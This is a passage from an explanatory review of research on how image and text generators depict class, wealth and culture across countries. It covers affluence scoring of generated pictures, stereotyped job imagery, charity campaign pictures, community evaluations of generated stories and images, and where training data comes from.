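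FLUX.1's diversity ranking of countries may also depend partly on the wording of the prompt. In a test with four countries and three objects, the researchers changed the wording slightly, for example from "a photo of a house in" to "a house located in". The new ranking had a correlation of only 0.45 with the original, compared with 0.80 for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

### Roads, stoves and lawns

GeoDiv also records what is in the pictures. Language models wrote multiple-choice questions about each object and its background, such as whether a roof is flat or what kind of road is visible, and Gemini answered them for every picture. Its answers matched the majority answer of three human annotators 86 percent of the time.

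The background of a car picture depended heavily on the country. Across the four models, 77 percent of the Nigerian pictures showed a dirt or gravel road, while 85 percent of the American pictures showed a paved one. Dense buildings stood behind the car in 57 percent of the Indian pictures and 17 percent of those from the United Arab Emirates.

Some of the household details are more revealing because they suggest an income without showing obvious poverty:

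- Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew stoves with several burners for the United Kingdom and the United States, and stoves with a single burner for India, Nigeria and Egypt.
- In pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5, leather bags appeared only for the United Kingdom, the United States, Italy and Japan.
- Stable Diffusion 3 Medium put American houses on grass, and Indian, Nigerian and Egyptian ones on dirt or gravel.
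- FLUX.1 always drew shopfronts with their lights on, except in Nigeria.

Other details have more to do with building styles than with wealth. Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed 99 percent of Egyptian houses as stone and 88 percent of British ones as brick. Britain has many brick houses, so the British figure may not be far off. The Egyptian figure looks more like a stereotype, since many homes in Egypt are apartments in concrete and brick buildings.

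Several models also put household objects outdoors. In GeoDE, a set of real photographs, 88 percent of chairs and 96 percent of cooking pots were indoors. In pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, about 1 percent of each were. FLUX.1 put 84 percent of chairs and 57 percent of pots indoors. Gemini rates affluence from the whole scene, and a pot over an open fire in a yard looks poorer than the same pot in a kitchen. This difference in setting could explain part of the affluence gap between the two models, although the paper doesn't test this. It can't explain the gap for houses, which are outdoors in every set.

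### Does the gap exaggerate real differences in income?

Japan is much richer than India, so a model that gave both countries the same affluence would also be misleading. Basu, Singh and colleagues call the pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia "disproportionately impoverished", but they don't compare their scores with the distribution of household incomes or housing conditions in any country. The study also has no figure for how often cars in Nigeria are actually on unpaved roads. A gap of 1.22 points might exaggerate, match or understate the real difference.

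The order of the countries is better evidence of bias than the size of the gap. Colombia is in the bottom group with India and Nigeria, although its income per person is well above theirs. Its income per person is also higher than in Indonesia and the Philippines, which looked richer in the pictures. Average income can be a poor guide to typical homes in a country as unequal as Colombia, but inequality alone seems unlikely to explain why Colombia ranks below Indonesia and the Philippines.

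A narrow range of pictures could also misrepresent a country, even if the average were right. Pictures of India and Japan varied least in affluence and maintenance, though India clearly has homes at every level. But people may see more variety in these pictures than Gemini does. In a separate test, Indian raters scored pictures of India that three of the models had made from ordinary prompts. Their scores gave an affluence diversity of 0.52 to 0.62, or between 3.1 and 3.5 levels, while Gemini's average across all countries was 0.36. This is a good reason to check whether Gemini misses variety, but it doesn't prove that it does, because disagreement between raters would raise the human figure and the two tests may not have covered the same objects.

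In the same test, the models drew both richer and poorer homes in India when the prompt stated the level of affluence, and diversity rose to between 0.87 and 0.94. Users could therefore override the default lack of variety, whereas Bianchi and colleagues found that prompts asking for wealth could fail altogether.

To compare the models with reality, Basu, Singh and colleagues applied GeoDiv to GeoDE, whose photographs come from crowd workers. These are the average diversity scores:

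| What varies | Real photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the object | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Background | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Maintenance | 0.61 | 0.34 |

This is convincing evidence that the models draw everyday objects with too little variety, especially in their condition. Real chairs have scratches and faded covers more often than generated ones.

The real photographs also had the highest diversity in affluence, but the paper calls the generated pictures comparable. This weakens the conclusion that the models show too narrow a range of wealth. The difference may be small because crowd workers need a phone and an internet connection, so their homes cover only part of the range, or because the five-point scale is too coarse to pick up the differences.

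GeoDE can't show whether the models make particular countries look too poor. It has no photographs from India or the United States, and the researchers discuss its variety but not whether real homes would score higher or lower than generated ones. It does offer some evidence that the models exaggerate local character. When Gemini rated how culturally specific the pictures looked, GeoDE averaged 1.87 out of 5, compared with 2.66 for FLUX.1 and 3.28 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Gemini agreed with human raters much less on this question, at 0.41, so the researchers compared only the countries where agreement was at least moderate.

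Photographs sorted by household income would provide a better test. One such collection, Dollar Street, shows stoves, beds, toilets and other belongings in homes around the world, along with each family's monthly income. Researchers could use it to check whether Gemini gives similar scores to homes with similar incomes in different countries. If Indian kitchens consistently scored lower than Colombian ones at the same income, part of the gap would come from the scorer.

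Researchers could calculate a country's expected affluence score by averaging the scores of Dollar Street photographs at each income level, then weighting each average by the share of households at that level. In a hypothetical country, 50 percent of households have low incomes, 40 percent have middle incomes and 10 percent have high incomes, and photographs of their homes average 2, 3 and 4.5 respectively. The expected score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 2.65. A model whose images averaged 2.3 would make the country look too poor by 0.35 points, and one whose images averaged 3.8 would make it look too rich by 1.15. Dollar Street includes only a few homes in most countries, so this method would give only a rough estimate of the bias.

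### Success, pleasure and failure

Class also appears in pictures when the prompt names neither a country nor an income. De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, tested this with newer models: FLUX.2 9B, Qwen-Image, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For each value on a list used in cross-cultural psychology research, they wrote a positive and a negative prompt, such as "a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person". The models generated 28,000 pictures from the 140 prompts.

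A vision-language model described the people, clothes, objects, setting and action in each picture. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into 121 types of scene, then used text-matching software to give each type a social label, such as formal, affluent, everyday or hardship.

Pictures of a successful person nearly always showed office work, and 62.8 percent showed a man in a suit at a desk. People in an earlier psychology study associated success with sports training and exams as well as careers. The comparison is approximate because they were listing typical situations, which encourages variety.

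Manual and service work hardly appeared. Only 1.7 percent of the pictures from positive prompts had the label for occupational clothing and tools, such as aprons and lab coats. More than half of those came from prompts for two values, creativity and national security, and mostly showed men painting at easels and uniformed men with rifles. Nurses, cooks and mechanics therefore appeared in even fewer than 1.7 percent of the pictures. Manual and service work is similarly scarce when language models invent people's jobs.

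The mix of settings and social labels stayed largely the same when the researchers asked for "a group of successful people" or "an image representing success", so these patterns don't seem to come from the original prompt's focus on a single person.

The study labelled 57.8 percent of its pictures of pleasure as affluent. That equals the combined share of the three most common scenes: women in swimwear on a beach (27.7 percent), women in silk robes with wine (15.8 percent) and women drinking cocktails by the beach (14.3 percent). The study evidently counted the swimwear scenes as affluent, although its own definitions list swimsuits under recreation. A day at the beach can be free, and if those scenes were not counted as affluent, the share would fall to 30.1 percent.

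The hardship label was most common in images from the negative prompts for wealth (47.5 percent) and duty (38 percent). The negative prompt for wealth was "a poor person", so the user had asked for signs of poverty. The one for duty was apparently "a neglectful person", which a model could easily confuse with "a neglected person".

The results for "an unsuccessful person" and "an unambitious person" are more revealing, because neither prompt mentions money. Signs of hardship, such as ruins and torn clothes, appeared in 20.7 percent of the pictures for the first prompt and 13.3 percent for the second. An unambitious person can live comfortably, so pictures that show one in rags repeat the idea that people are poor because they don't try.

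### Class in the explanation of events

Some of the most recent commercial models also treat people in different jobs differently when a picture tells a story. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) examines whether storyboards and comics reveal stereotypes that single photos hide. Its prompts described two people without saying which of them had done something. The models tested included OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro.

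In one scenario, either a truck driver or an optometrist had failed to help with an event. When a model chose the truck driver, it showed the driver struggling or confused, but when it chose the optometrist, it gave a busy schedule as the excuse. An audit that recorded only who failed to help would miss this difference.

The study covered seven kinds of bias, and its published rates combine all seven. Socioeconomic status accounted for 20 of the 140 prompts. In the four commercial models, stereotyped results rose from 26 percent of photos to 44 percent of comics. Park and colleagues conclude that comics amplify stereotypes, but their rates also imply that results going against the stereotype rose from about 12 percent to 37 percent. Comics made the models choose between the two people much more often, but only 54 percent of those choices followed the stereotype, compared with 69 percent in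 photos. The truck driver's story is still a good example of class bias, but the totals don't show that class bias is worse in comics.

### Skin tone and the prestige of jobs

Generated images can also link class to race. When Bianchi and colleagues asked the 2022 version of Stable Diffusion for the face of "a poor person", it produced faces with dark skin and stereotypically Black features. They object to the prompt as well as the results, because nothing about a face shows how much money someone has. A model given this prompt has to use some other feature as a sign of poverty.

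In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) measured the link between skin tone and occupation. They used Realistic Vision 5.1, a version of Stable Diffusion, to generate 50 headshots for each of 30 jobs, ten each of high, moderate and low prestige. Software then measured the colour of each face and assigned it to one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

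In high-prestige jobs such as doctor, 69 percent of the faces were type II and fewer than 2 percent were type V or VI. In low-prestige jobs, more than 48 percent were type V or VI and 24 percent were type I or II. Moderate-prestige jobs were in between.

The pattern is too strong to be chance, but the study doesn't show how far it departs from reality, because it doesn't compare these pictures with the people who do the jobs. Lighting also affects the results. Farm workers may appear in harsher light than doctors, and the software would count a shaded or tanned face as darker. This could explain some of the difference, but hardly a rise from 2 percent to 48 percent.

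The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Nizam and Davis also tested three other old models, SDXL Turbo, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 2, and the results varied widely. In each model, skin tones were least evenly distributed in high-prestige jobs, but DALL-E 2 came fairly close to an even distribution in all three groups. The figures for Realistic Vision therefore don't show how image models in general behave, let alone current commercial ones.

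Viewers may not agree on a generated person's class. For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 young social media users in the United Kingdom to rate full-length pictures of people from two open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite. The users guessed that the person was middle class in 40.4 percent of their answers, and between lower and middle class in 28.7 percent. But their agreement on class was only 0.234 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.765 on skin tone.

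An average class score for pictures like these would be of little use because it would hide how differently viewers saw them. Rooms, streets and belongings probably show wealth more clearly than bodies do. GeoDiv's scoring of whole scenes is therefore more promising than guessing a person's class from their appearance, although it has problems in comparing countries.

### Pictures of poverty in health and charity campaigns

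Global health organisations have long used photographs of white helpers caring for suffering Black children. In *Reflections before the storm*, a commentary in The Lancet Global Health, Alenichev, Kingori and Peeters Grietens (2023) tried to reverse these roles using the image generator Midjourney. They asked for Black African doctors treating poor white children, but the children in the pictures were nearly always Black. The test was small and informal, and Midjourney has changed a great deal since. The result shows a failure to follow instructions as well as a biased default.

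Aid organisations have since published AI-made pictures of their own. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that Alenichev had collected more than 100 generated images of extreme poverty from social media campaigns by charities and individuals. Many repeated familiar motifs such as cracked earth and children with empty plates. The newspaper cited a 2023 video against child marriage by the Dutch branch of Plan International that included a generated picture of a girl with a black eye. It also found generated pictures of poverty for sale on stock photo sites.

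Charities have a serious argument for using such pictures, because a real photograph of an abused or hungry child exposes that child to strangers, often without meaningful consent. Plan International said it had used AI to protect the privacy and dignity of real girls. But generated pictures protect only the individual child, and if they show every hungry child with the same skin colour in the same village, they still affect how viewers see everyone who resembles those children.

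Alenichev's collection shows that organisations use these pictures, but not how often, because it isn't a representative sample of charity campaigns. It is also weak evidence of what models depict by default. A charity that wants a picture of hunger will ask for one, and without the original prompt, researchers can't tell whether a detail such as cracked earth came from the request or from the model.

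## What members of the depicted cultures say about the outputs

Some mistakes in generated stories and pictures are noticeable only to people who know the place. In one story by GPT-4, stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar, the holiest site in Sikhism, sell chicken tikka. Selling meat there could upset worshippers, but a foreign reader would probably take the detail as accurate. In another story, a wedding guest wears a *mundavalya*, an ornament from Maharashtra that only the bride and groom wear. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collected both corrections from Indian readers. Both passages would score well in an audit that counted references to Indian food and jewellery.

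Other mistakes involve details from the wrong culture. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 19 people from five African communities mark up illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. Seven language models, including GPT-4.1, wrote the text, and FLUX.1 Kontext [pro] drew the pictures. Luo and Kikuyu readers in Kenya and Xhosa readers in South Africa objected to *sadza*, a Zimbabwean food, in stories about their own communities. One story described *umxhentso*, a Xhosa dance, as a food. The Mozambican stories were in fluent Portuguese, but a reader noticed that the verb forms were typically Brazilian.

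Readers also objected to stories that contained no obvious mistakes. A Xhosa participant called one a story "anybody from any culture could narrate". Ochieng and colleagues therefore count omission as a type of failure. An audit that counts only errors would give a good score to a model that avoids them by leaving out everything specific.

### Early focus groups in South Asia

In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues ran some of the first focus groups on generated pictures, with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. The participants suggested prompts for the researchers to run on four image models of the time, then discussed the results and described three kinds of failure. The models couldn't depict some cultural subjects at all, defaulted to dominant cultures, and repeated stereotypes.

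The participants expected accurate pictures of subjects with an established appearance, such as the Badshahi Mosque in Lahore or the former Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. They didn't expect one correct picture of a South Asian family, since families vary. This distinction is still useful, although the models studied are long out of date.

Each participant reviewed pictures from only four or five prompts, so the study can't show how common the failures were. Qadri and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants probably came mostly from the urban upper class, because they had to speak English and many worked at universities. Such participants may miss errors in pictures of poor households.

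### Seven kinds of mistake in stories about India

Bhagat and colleagues began with 24 people at an academic institution in India, nine in focus groups and 15 in individual surveys. The participants read stories GPT-4 had written in English about festivals, weddings, childhoods and daily life in their own regions, and highlighted whatever seemed wrong. The researchers sorted the participants' comments into seven categories.

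| Category | Example from the stories | What the reader objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A family cooks *khakhra* for breakfast | It is usually a ready-to-eat snack |
| Unlikely scenario | Decorations fill the streets of Pune for a wedding | No ordinary couple could afford this |
| Cliché | Every South Indian household drinks filter coffee | Many people prefer tea |
| Oversimplification | A Kolkata wedding has *rangoli* floor art | The local art has its own name, *alpana* |
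| Factual error | A camel ride leads into the desert at the edge of Jodhpur | There is no desert there |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | A character calls an aunt *Phuphaji* | The word means an uncle |
| Logical error | The priest at a temple is called Father Thomas | Father Thomas would work in a church |

A generated story can be clichéd even when each detail is accurate. In one, a meal included *rajma chawal* (beans and rice) and *sarson ka saag* (mustard greens). Both dishes are typical in Amritsar, but a reader from there pointed out that people don't usually eat them at the same meal. Another participant said of the stories, "I would say the writer is not from India".

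### How often the mistakes occur

For the main study, Bhagat and colleagues recruited 108 annotators from 71 Indian cities, towns and villages. Each annotator read five stories of about 1,000 words set in the place they knew best, some in English and some in their own language, which was one of 13 the paper calls Indic. The annotators highlighted and categorized each mistake and could explain it in a comment.

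They marked 2,925 mistakes in 540 stories, an average of 5.4 per story, and found at least one in 88 percent of the stories. This table shows the results for the six models, all older than today's leading ones. GPT-4 counted the cultural references, such as foods, clothes and customs.

| Model | Mistakes per story | Cultural references per story | References that were wrong | Relatability (1 to 5) |
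|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama made the fewest mistakes per story, but mainly because it included so few cultural references. It got those references wrong almost twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Aya, whose developers designed it to be multilingual and multicultural, came last on three of the four measures.

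The 88 percent figure includes stories whose only mistakes were in spelling or logic. Only one person read each story, looking for mistakes, and some annotators may have been more tolerant than others. The study also has no stories by human writers for comparison, and a novelist from Delhi might well make several mistakes in a story about a small town in Manipur. Stories with more mistakes tended to get lower relatability ratings, but the correlation was only −0.27, so the ratings depended mostly on other things.

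Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56 percent more mistakes than stories in English. Stories in nine languages with less training data, such as Odia and Malayalam, had four times as many. Most of the increase came from linguistic mistakes. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 in the first group of languages and 0.4 in the second, although Bhagat and colleagues conclude that cultural misrepresentation is worse in Indic languages.

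The researchers attribute this fall to the smaller number of cultural references in Indic stories, but that can't be the whole explanation. Cultural inaccuracies halved, while the median story in the second group had only 11 fewer references than the median English one, about a sixth of the overall average of 69. Perhaps annotators who had to correct the grammar in every paragraph marked fewer of the cultural details.

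The results for lesser-known places are better evidence of a gap in cultural knowledge. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had about one more mistake than those set in cities of a million or more. Cultural inaccuracies and factual errors increased most, so poor grammar in the less common languages is unlikely to explain the difference. Models probably learn less about small towns because people write less about them online.

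### Correct answers and incorrect stories

Bhagat and colleagues turned the mistakes into a quiz to find out whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. In one story, a wedding smells of *pakhala* (fermented rice) and other Odia dishes, although people don't typically serve *pakhala* at wedding feasts. The quiz question based on this story was which of three dishes is typically not served at a wedding feast. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions and 61 people checked them, leaving 568 in English and 1,115 in Indic languages.

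The six models answered 77 percent of the English questions and 60 percent of the Indic ones correctly, which Bhagat and colleagues find surprising given how many of the stories contained mistakes. The two results are compatible because the average story had 69 cultural references, about 8 percent of which were wrong. A model can therefore get more than nine in ten references right and still make a mistake in almost every story.

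A second comparison gives stronger evidence that models can get details wrong in stories even when they can answer questions about them correctly. When the researchers tested each model only on questions based on mistakes in its own stories, the models answered an average of 76 percent correctly in English and 60 percent in Indic languages. Missing knowledge still explains some of the errors, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 86 to 78 percent on its own mistakes, and Aya correctly answered only 37 percent of the questions about its own mistakes in Indic languages.

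Guessing accounts for little of these scores. About 43 percent of the English questions were multiple choice or true-or-false. If the multiple-choice questions had three options each, guessing at random on both types would earn only 17 percent of the total marks. However, some questions don't test cultural knowledge. One asks which of two sentences contains a cliché, which a model could work out from the wording. Some scores could also be too low, since pairs of checkers agreed only 68.5 percent of the time on whether a question had a single correct answer.

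One likely reason for the gap is that a question points to the relevant fact. The answer to what people don't serve at an Odia wedding depends on whether each dish is suitable. A story about the wedding calls for a list of Odia dishes, and *pakhala* is very likely to appear in it because the prompt doesn't mention suitability. A closer test would give each model its own story and ask it to find the mistakes without any hints.

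*LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. The researchers extracted everyday cultural knowledge from language models and added it to the prompts for short stories. Human raters judged the resulting English stories better for all nine combinations of model and country, and cultural relevance improved the most. The knowledge was already available in a language model, but the stories used more of it when the prompt included it.

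### Stated and unstated expectations in pictures

An image prompt also relies on knowledge that it doesn't state. *CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding". The bride, the groom and the vows are explicit expectations because the prompt names them. The priest and the sacred fire are implicit expectations, which people who know Hindu weddings expect to see even though the prompt doesn't mention them.

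The researchers used GPT-4o to write prompts from statements in the Cultural Atlas, an educational reference work. The prompts covered family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in ten countries: Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. After language models and then people from each country checked the prompts, 983 remained. Four image models then produced 3,637 images, and three people from the relevant country rated each one. Imagen 3 refused 290 of the prompts, mostly because of rules against depicting children.

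Raters found something missing or wrong in 44 percent of their ratings. In 68 percent of those ratings, the picture failed to meet an explicit expectation, meaning one stated in the prompt, and in 49 percent it failed to meet an implicit one. Some pictures failed in both ways. The models therefore failed more often on explicit expectations (about 30 percent of all ratings) than on implicit ones (about 22 percent).

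OpenAI's GPT-Image scored 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well its pictures met explicit and implicit expectations, followed by Imagen 3 (0.79), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (0.66) and FLUX.1 [dev] (0.63). GPT-Image failed the two kinds of expectation about equally often, whereas Stable Diffusion and FLUX mostly failed explicit ones. This suggests that as models follow prompts more accurately, missing cultural details make up more of the remaining problems.

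The mix of complaints also differed between countries. About two thirds of the comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned explicit elements, compared with about a third of those from Japan and Iran. Nayak and colleagues conclude that models fail more on implicit expectations in Asia and the Middle East, but the shares alone can't establish this, because the implicit share is also higher when there are fewer explicit complaints. If 100 ratings in one country produce 30 explicit and 15 implicit complaints, and 100 ratings in another produce 10 and 15, the implicit share is 33 percent in the first and 60 percent in the second, even though the number of implicit complaints is the same.

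In another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the 20 lowest-scoring prompts for each country, adding the kinds of objects, relatives and settings that pictures tended to leave out. The average score of FLUX's pictures rose from 7.3 to 8.4 on VIEScore, an automatic measure that uses GPT-4o to rate them. Some of this rise is probably due to chance, because prompts chosen for their low scores tend to score higher when run again. But the test shows that a language model can often supply details the image model leaves out, such as the priest and the fire.

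Automatic measures didn't match the raters very well. The best, UnifiedReward, had a correlation of 0.31 with their judgements of how well a picture fitted its prompt. But the raters' correlation with one another was only 0.38, so much of the shortfall reflects disagreement among them. A more serious problem is that VIEScore's explanations for its scores often differed from the raters' complaints. Other language models rated the match at 2.19 out of 5 on average, so a developer who relied on those explanations would often fix the wrong thing.

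### Disagreement among people from the same country

For *Back to the Communities*, researchers at three British universities worked with 59 people from 19 countries. In workshops in March and April 2025, 34 participants generated pictures with Google's Gemini app and discussed how to judge them. Groups from eight countries, each including a member of the research team, then evaluated 312 Gemini pictures of people, breakfasts, birthdays and other subjects in their own countries.

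The Gemini evaluators found stereotypes in nearly 75 percent of the pictures and considered half of those demeaning. In *CulturalFrames*, raters flagged only 10 to 16 percent of each model's pictures as stereotyped. The two studies used different prompts and also presented the pictures differently. Raters in *CulturalFrames* saw one picture per model for each prompt, while the Gemini evaluators saw 39 pictures of their country and had written down their expectations beforehand. One picture of an Irish person with a pint of Guinness is unremarkable, but after seeing several family pictures with drinks in them, an Irish evaluator complained that everyone must think Irish people do nothing but drink.

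The repetition may come partly from the app. Similar prompts sent close together sometimes produced unusually similar pictures, and the researchers suspect that Gemini reused earlier work to save computation. This would make the model's range look narrower than it is, although ordinary users would see the same repetition.

People who found pictures stereotyped often disagreed about whether the stereotypes mattered. Swiss evaluators found stereotypes in every picture of Switzerland but considered none demeaning, because the country promotes the same idealised image to attract tourists. Ugandan evaluators considered 60 percent of the pictures of Uganda demeaning. The pictures showed rural poverty even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital, and the evaluators feared this would put tourists off.

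There were also disagreements within groups:

- A picture of a person in Switzerland showed Bavarian lederhosen. The only German-speaking Swiss evaluator gave it 1 out of 5 for coherence, while two French-speaking ones gave it 5 and 4.
- The Nigerian group's only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found a picture of a Nigerian demeaning. The two men didn't.
- The youngest South Korean evaluator objected to faces with double eyelids, which she linked to pressure on Koreans to look a certain way. Two evaluators aged 57 saw nothing demeaning in the same picture.
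- Irish evaluators who lived abroad minded the Guinness more than those in Ireland, because it reminded them of remarks that people had made to them.

Unlike the other three cases, the lederhosen case has a correct answer. Lederhosen are Bavarian, and a majority vote would have missed the mistake. In the other cases, nobody has the facts wrong. The evaluators are reporting how a picture affects people in their position, and averaging their responses would hide the differences the researchers wanted to find.

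Raters agreed with each other more in groups whose members were similar. The Irish and Pakistani groups, which had high agreement, consisted entirely of women of about the same age. Their agreement may only reflect this similarity, although researchers usually take agreement between raters as a sign of reliable data. With about three people per group, these patterns are suggestive at best.

In five of the eight groups, people complained that the clothes were too elaborate or too old-fashioned for everyday life. The paper calls this exoticism, a term it takes from Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues' study of how image generators depict India, *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures*. Mexican evaluators thought the decorations in their pictures came from *Coco*, a 2017 Pixar film about the Day of the Dead. This is plausible, but evaluators can't see the training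 data.

Some participants couldn't get a recognisable picture of their culture. A workshop participant from Myanmar had tried almost every image generator he could find, but none produced faces or objects that looked like those of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the country. Other participants suggested that a model should warn users when it lacks information about a community instead of depicting neighbouring ones.

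### Characters whom writers left undescribed

Fiction writers are well placed to notice what a model assumes by default because they often leave a character undescribed on purpose. In *Fabula*, Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) tested a Google DeepMind writing app with 42 writers, producers and academics. Of these, 25 used it in three-hour sessions, when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One writer, who had deliberately left the characters' identities unspecified, reported that "people were white and middle class". Another said the model always defaulted to white, cisgender characters, and a third noticed white Western names. A fourth used gender-neutral terms for a character, but the model kept turning the character into a white man in his forties.

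Only the first of these writers mentioned class, so the study offers much less evidence of a middle-class default than of a white one. The researchers didn't count characters, and they found participants through personal contacts, many of them in British theatre. The app also now uses newer models. Still, the comments are consistent with the audits in which language models gave far too many characters professional jobs.

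Naming an identity in the prompt didn't always improve the output. When a writer asked for a Muslim character, the model supplied a generic Muslim name and changed nothing else. Ochieng and colleagues call this forced insertion. One of their Kikuyu readers described a Kikuyu name as "thrown in" to a story whose other details belonged to different cultures. A program that identified characters by their names would count both characters as representation.

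Some participants in *Fabula* had the more basic objection that the plots themselves were Western. The app plans each story as scenes and smaller units called beats, following Western screenwriting manuals. A literature professor contrasted the emphasis on cause and effect in Aristotle's *Poetics* with the *Natya Shastra*, an ancient Indian treatise on drama that approaches plot more through emotion. A story could get every dish and ritual right and still use a plot structure from another culture. Most of the annotation schemes in these studies cover individual details, so they would probably miss this.

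### Who speaks for a culture

The findings of all these studies depend on whom the researchers asked. The categories in *TALES* come from students and staff with an average age of about 24. The annotators who applied them were much more varied, but the researchers matched stories to annotators by place and language, not by caste or class. A Brahmin teacher and a Dalit farm worker from the same village might object to different things in a story about the village. In the Nigerian group for *Back to the Communities*, evaluators looked for an Igbo breakfast and Igbo fabric. Hausa people, who live mainly in the north, would have looked for something else. Ochieng and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting Hausa people to judge Hausa stories.

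Reading the outputs also turns up different problems from counting what appears in them. Each *TALES* annotator read five stories, too few to notice that nearly all the weddings in a much larger set are Hindu. That pattern emerged from the caste and religion counts, which couldn't have shown that the guests were wearing the bride's jewellery.

Specialists notice further flaws. In Indian workshops for *Beyond Bias* (2026), prompts for Mughal miniatures, folk art and embroidery often produced ornate pictures that did not reproduce the composition, symbolism and texture of the originals, though an ordinary rater from the same city might have approved of them.

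Researchers disagree about how far they can turn such judgements into a checklist. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) asked pairs of blind or low-vision people and sighted partners to list what a picture of an object from their culture must show. This works best for things with a fixed form. *Back to the Communities* also planned a checklist but dropped it after workshop experts warned against a universal test of culture. One participant found the pictures unsettling but couldn't say why, and a list of required objects would not record that reaction.

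Asking people is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can rate the outputs instead. Ochieng and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.5, the same scoring instructions as their human readers. The models' scores correlated with the readers' scores at 0.82 to 0.89 for Luo stories, but only 0.26 to 0.40 for Xhosa stories. Xhosa readers agreed with one another about as much as Luo readers did, so disagreement among readers doesn't explain the difference.

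The models also misjudged the overall level of quality. Readers in Mozambique gave the stories about their community an average of 24.5 out of 100, and the models scored them 35 to 45 points higher. Two of the models, including GPT-5.5, scored Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points lower than readers did. Because the errors went in both directions, no single adjustment would correct the scores for every community.

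## Experiments that locate where the defaults come from

When prompted for a lawyer in Finland in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 system planned a picture with snow-dusted buildings and a Finnish flag. The snow could have several origins. Photographs of Finland in the training data may mostly show winter, or training or sampling may have turned a common feature into a constant one. The prompt's Finnish wording may have contributed, or the language model that rewrites prompts may have added the snow. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by auditing finished pictures. Studies that can distinguish them are fewer than audits, and most use open models, whose training data and intermediate versions researchers can inspect.

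### Where the training pictures come from

Image models learn from captioned pictures, mostly collected from the web. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) traced captions in three large English-language collections to countries. They took captions containing one of 20 common terms, such as "house", "road" or "wedding dress", and had Gemini 2.5 Flash identify which country, if any, each caption referred to. A classifier then removed pictures that didn't show the named item.

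Among the captions that mention a place, 48 percent refer to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. African countries account for 3.8 percent and South American ones for 1.8 percent. In the largest collection, Re-LAION2B-en, the number of captions that mention a country has a correlation of 0.84 with the size of its economy, but only 0.26 with its population.

In the Spanish-captioned part of the same collection, South America's share is 26.4 percent. A developer who trains a model only on English captions therefore discards much of the available material on the region.

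These figures leave out captions that mention no place, which probably matter most for defaults. Such captions make up 55 percent of those studied in Re-LAION2B-en. The share is 20 percent for "flag", 83 percent for "kitchen" and 85 percent for "living room". A prompt such as "a living room" resembles these captions, and no one has measured where the pictures attached to them come from. If Americans writing for other Americans seldom name the country, the American share could be even higher among these pictures, which would mean the training data itself shows markedness.

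A country's share of the data also doesn't determine how varied its pictures are. Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION2B-en, but its pictures are less varied and mostly show mountains, scenery and bridges. By the Vendi score, real pictures were on average 2.7 times as varied as those generated by Stable Diffusion 1.3, an early model trained on the original version of this dataset. The model tended to draw Indian cars as old and dilapidated, although the real pictures of Indian cars varied widely. Basu, Bahl and colleagues give examples of this rather than counts, but if the pattern is general, the model did more than copy the proportions in its data.

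Other results are also hard to explain by the amount of data alone. In *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025) had three people from each of ten countries compare generated images of landmarks, clothes and food with real photographs. Images of the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Mexico mostly ranked high, and those of Ethiopia and Azerbaijan mostly ranked low. But China came last in four of the nine rankings, and Azerbaijan came first for landmarks generated by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. These exceptions are limited evidence because each group rated only its own country, so three strict raters could put China last. The researchers also counted China among the well-represented countries because of its political and economic power, without measuring how many pictures of it were in any training set.

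### How closely models follow their data

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, directly measured the link between training data and output, though for gender rather than culture or class. They used software to label about 200 million people in this widely used training set. For more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared the share of women in the training pictures with the share in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. A linear fit between the two shares explained about 64 percent of the variation between categories.

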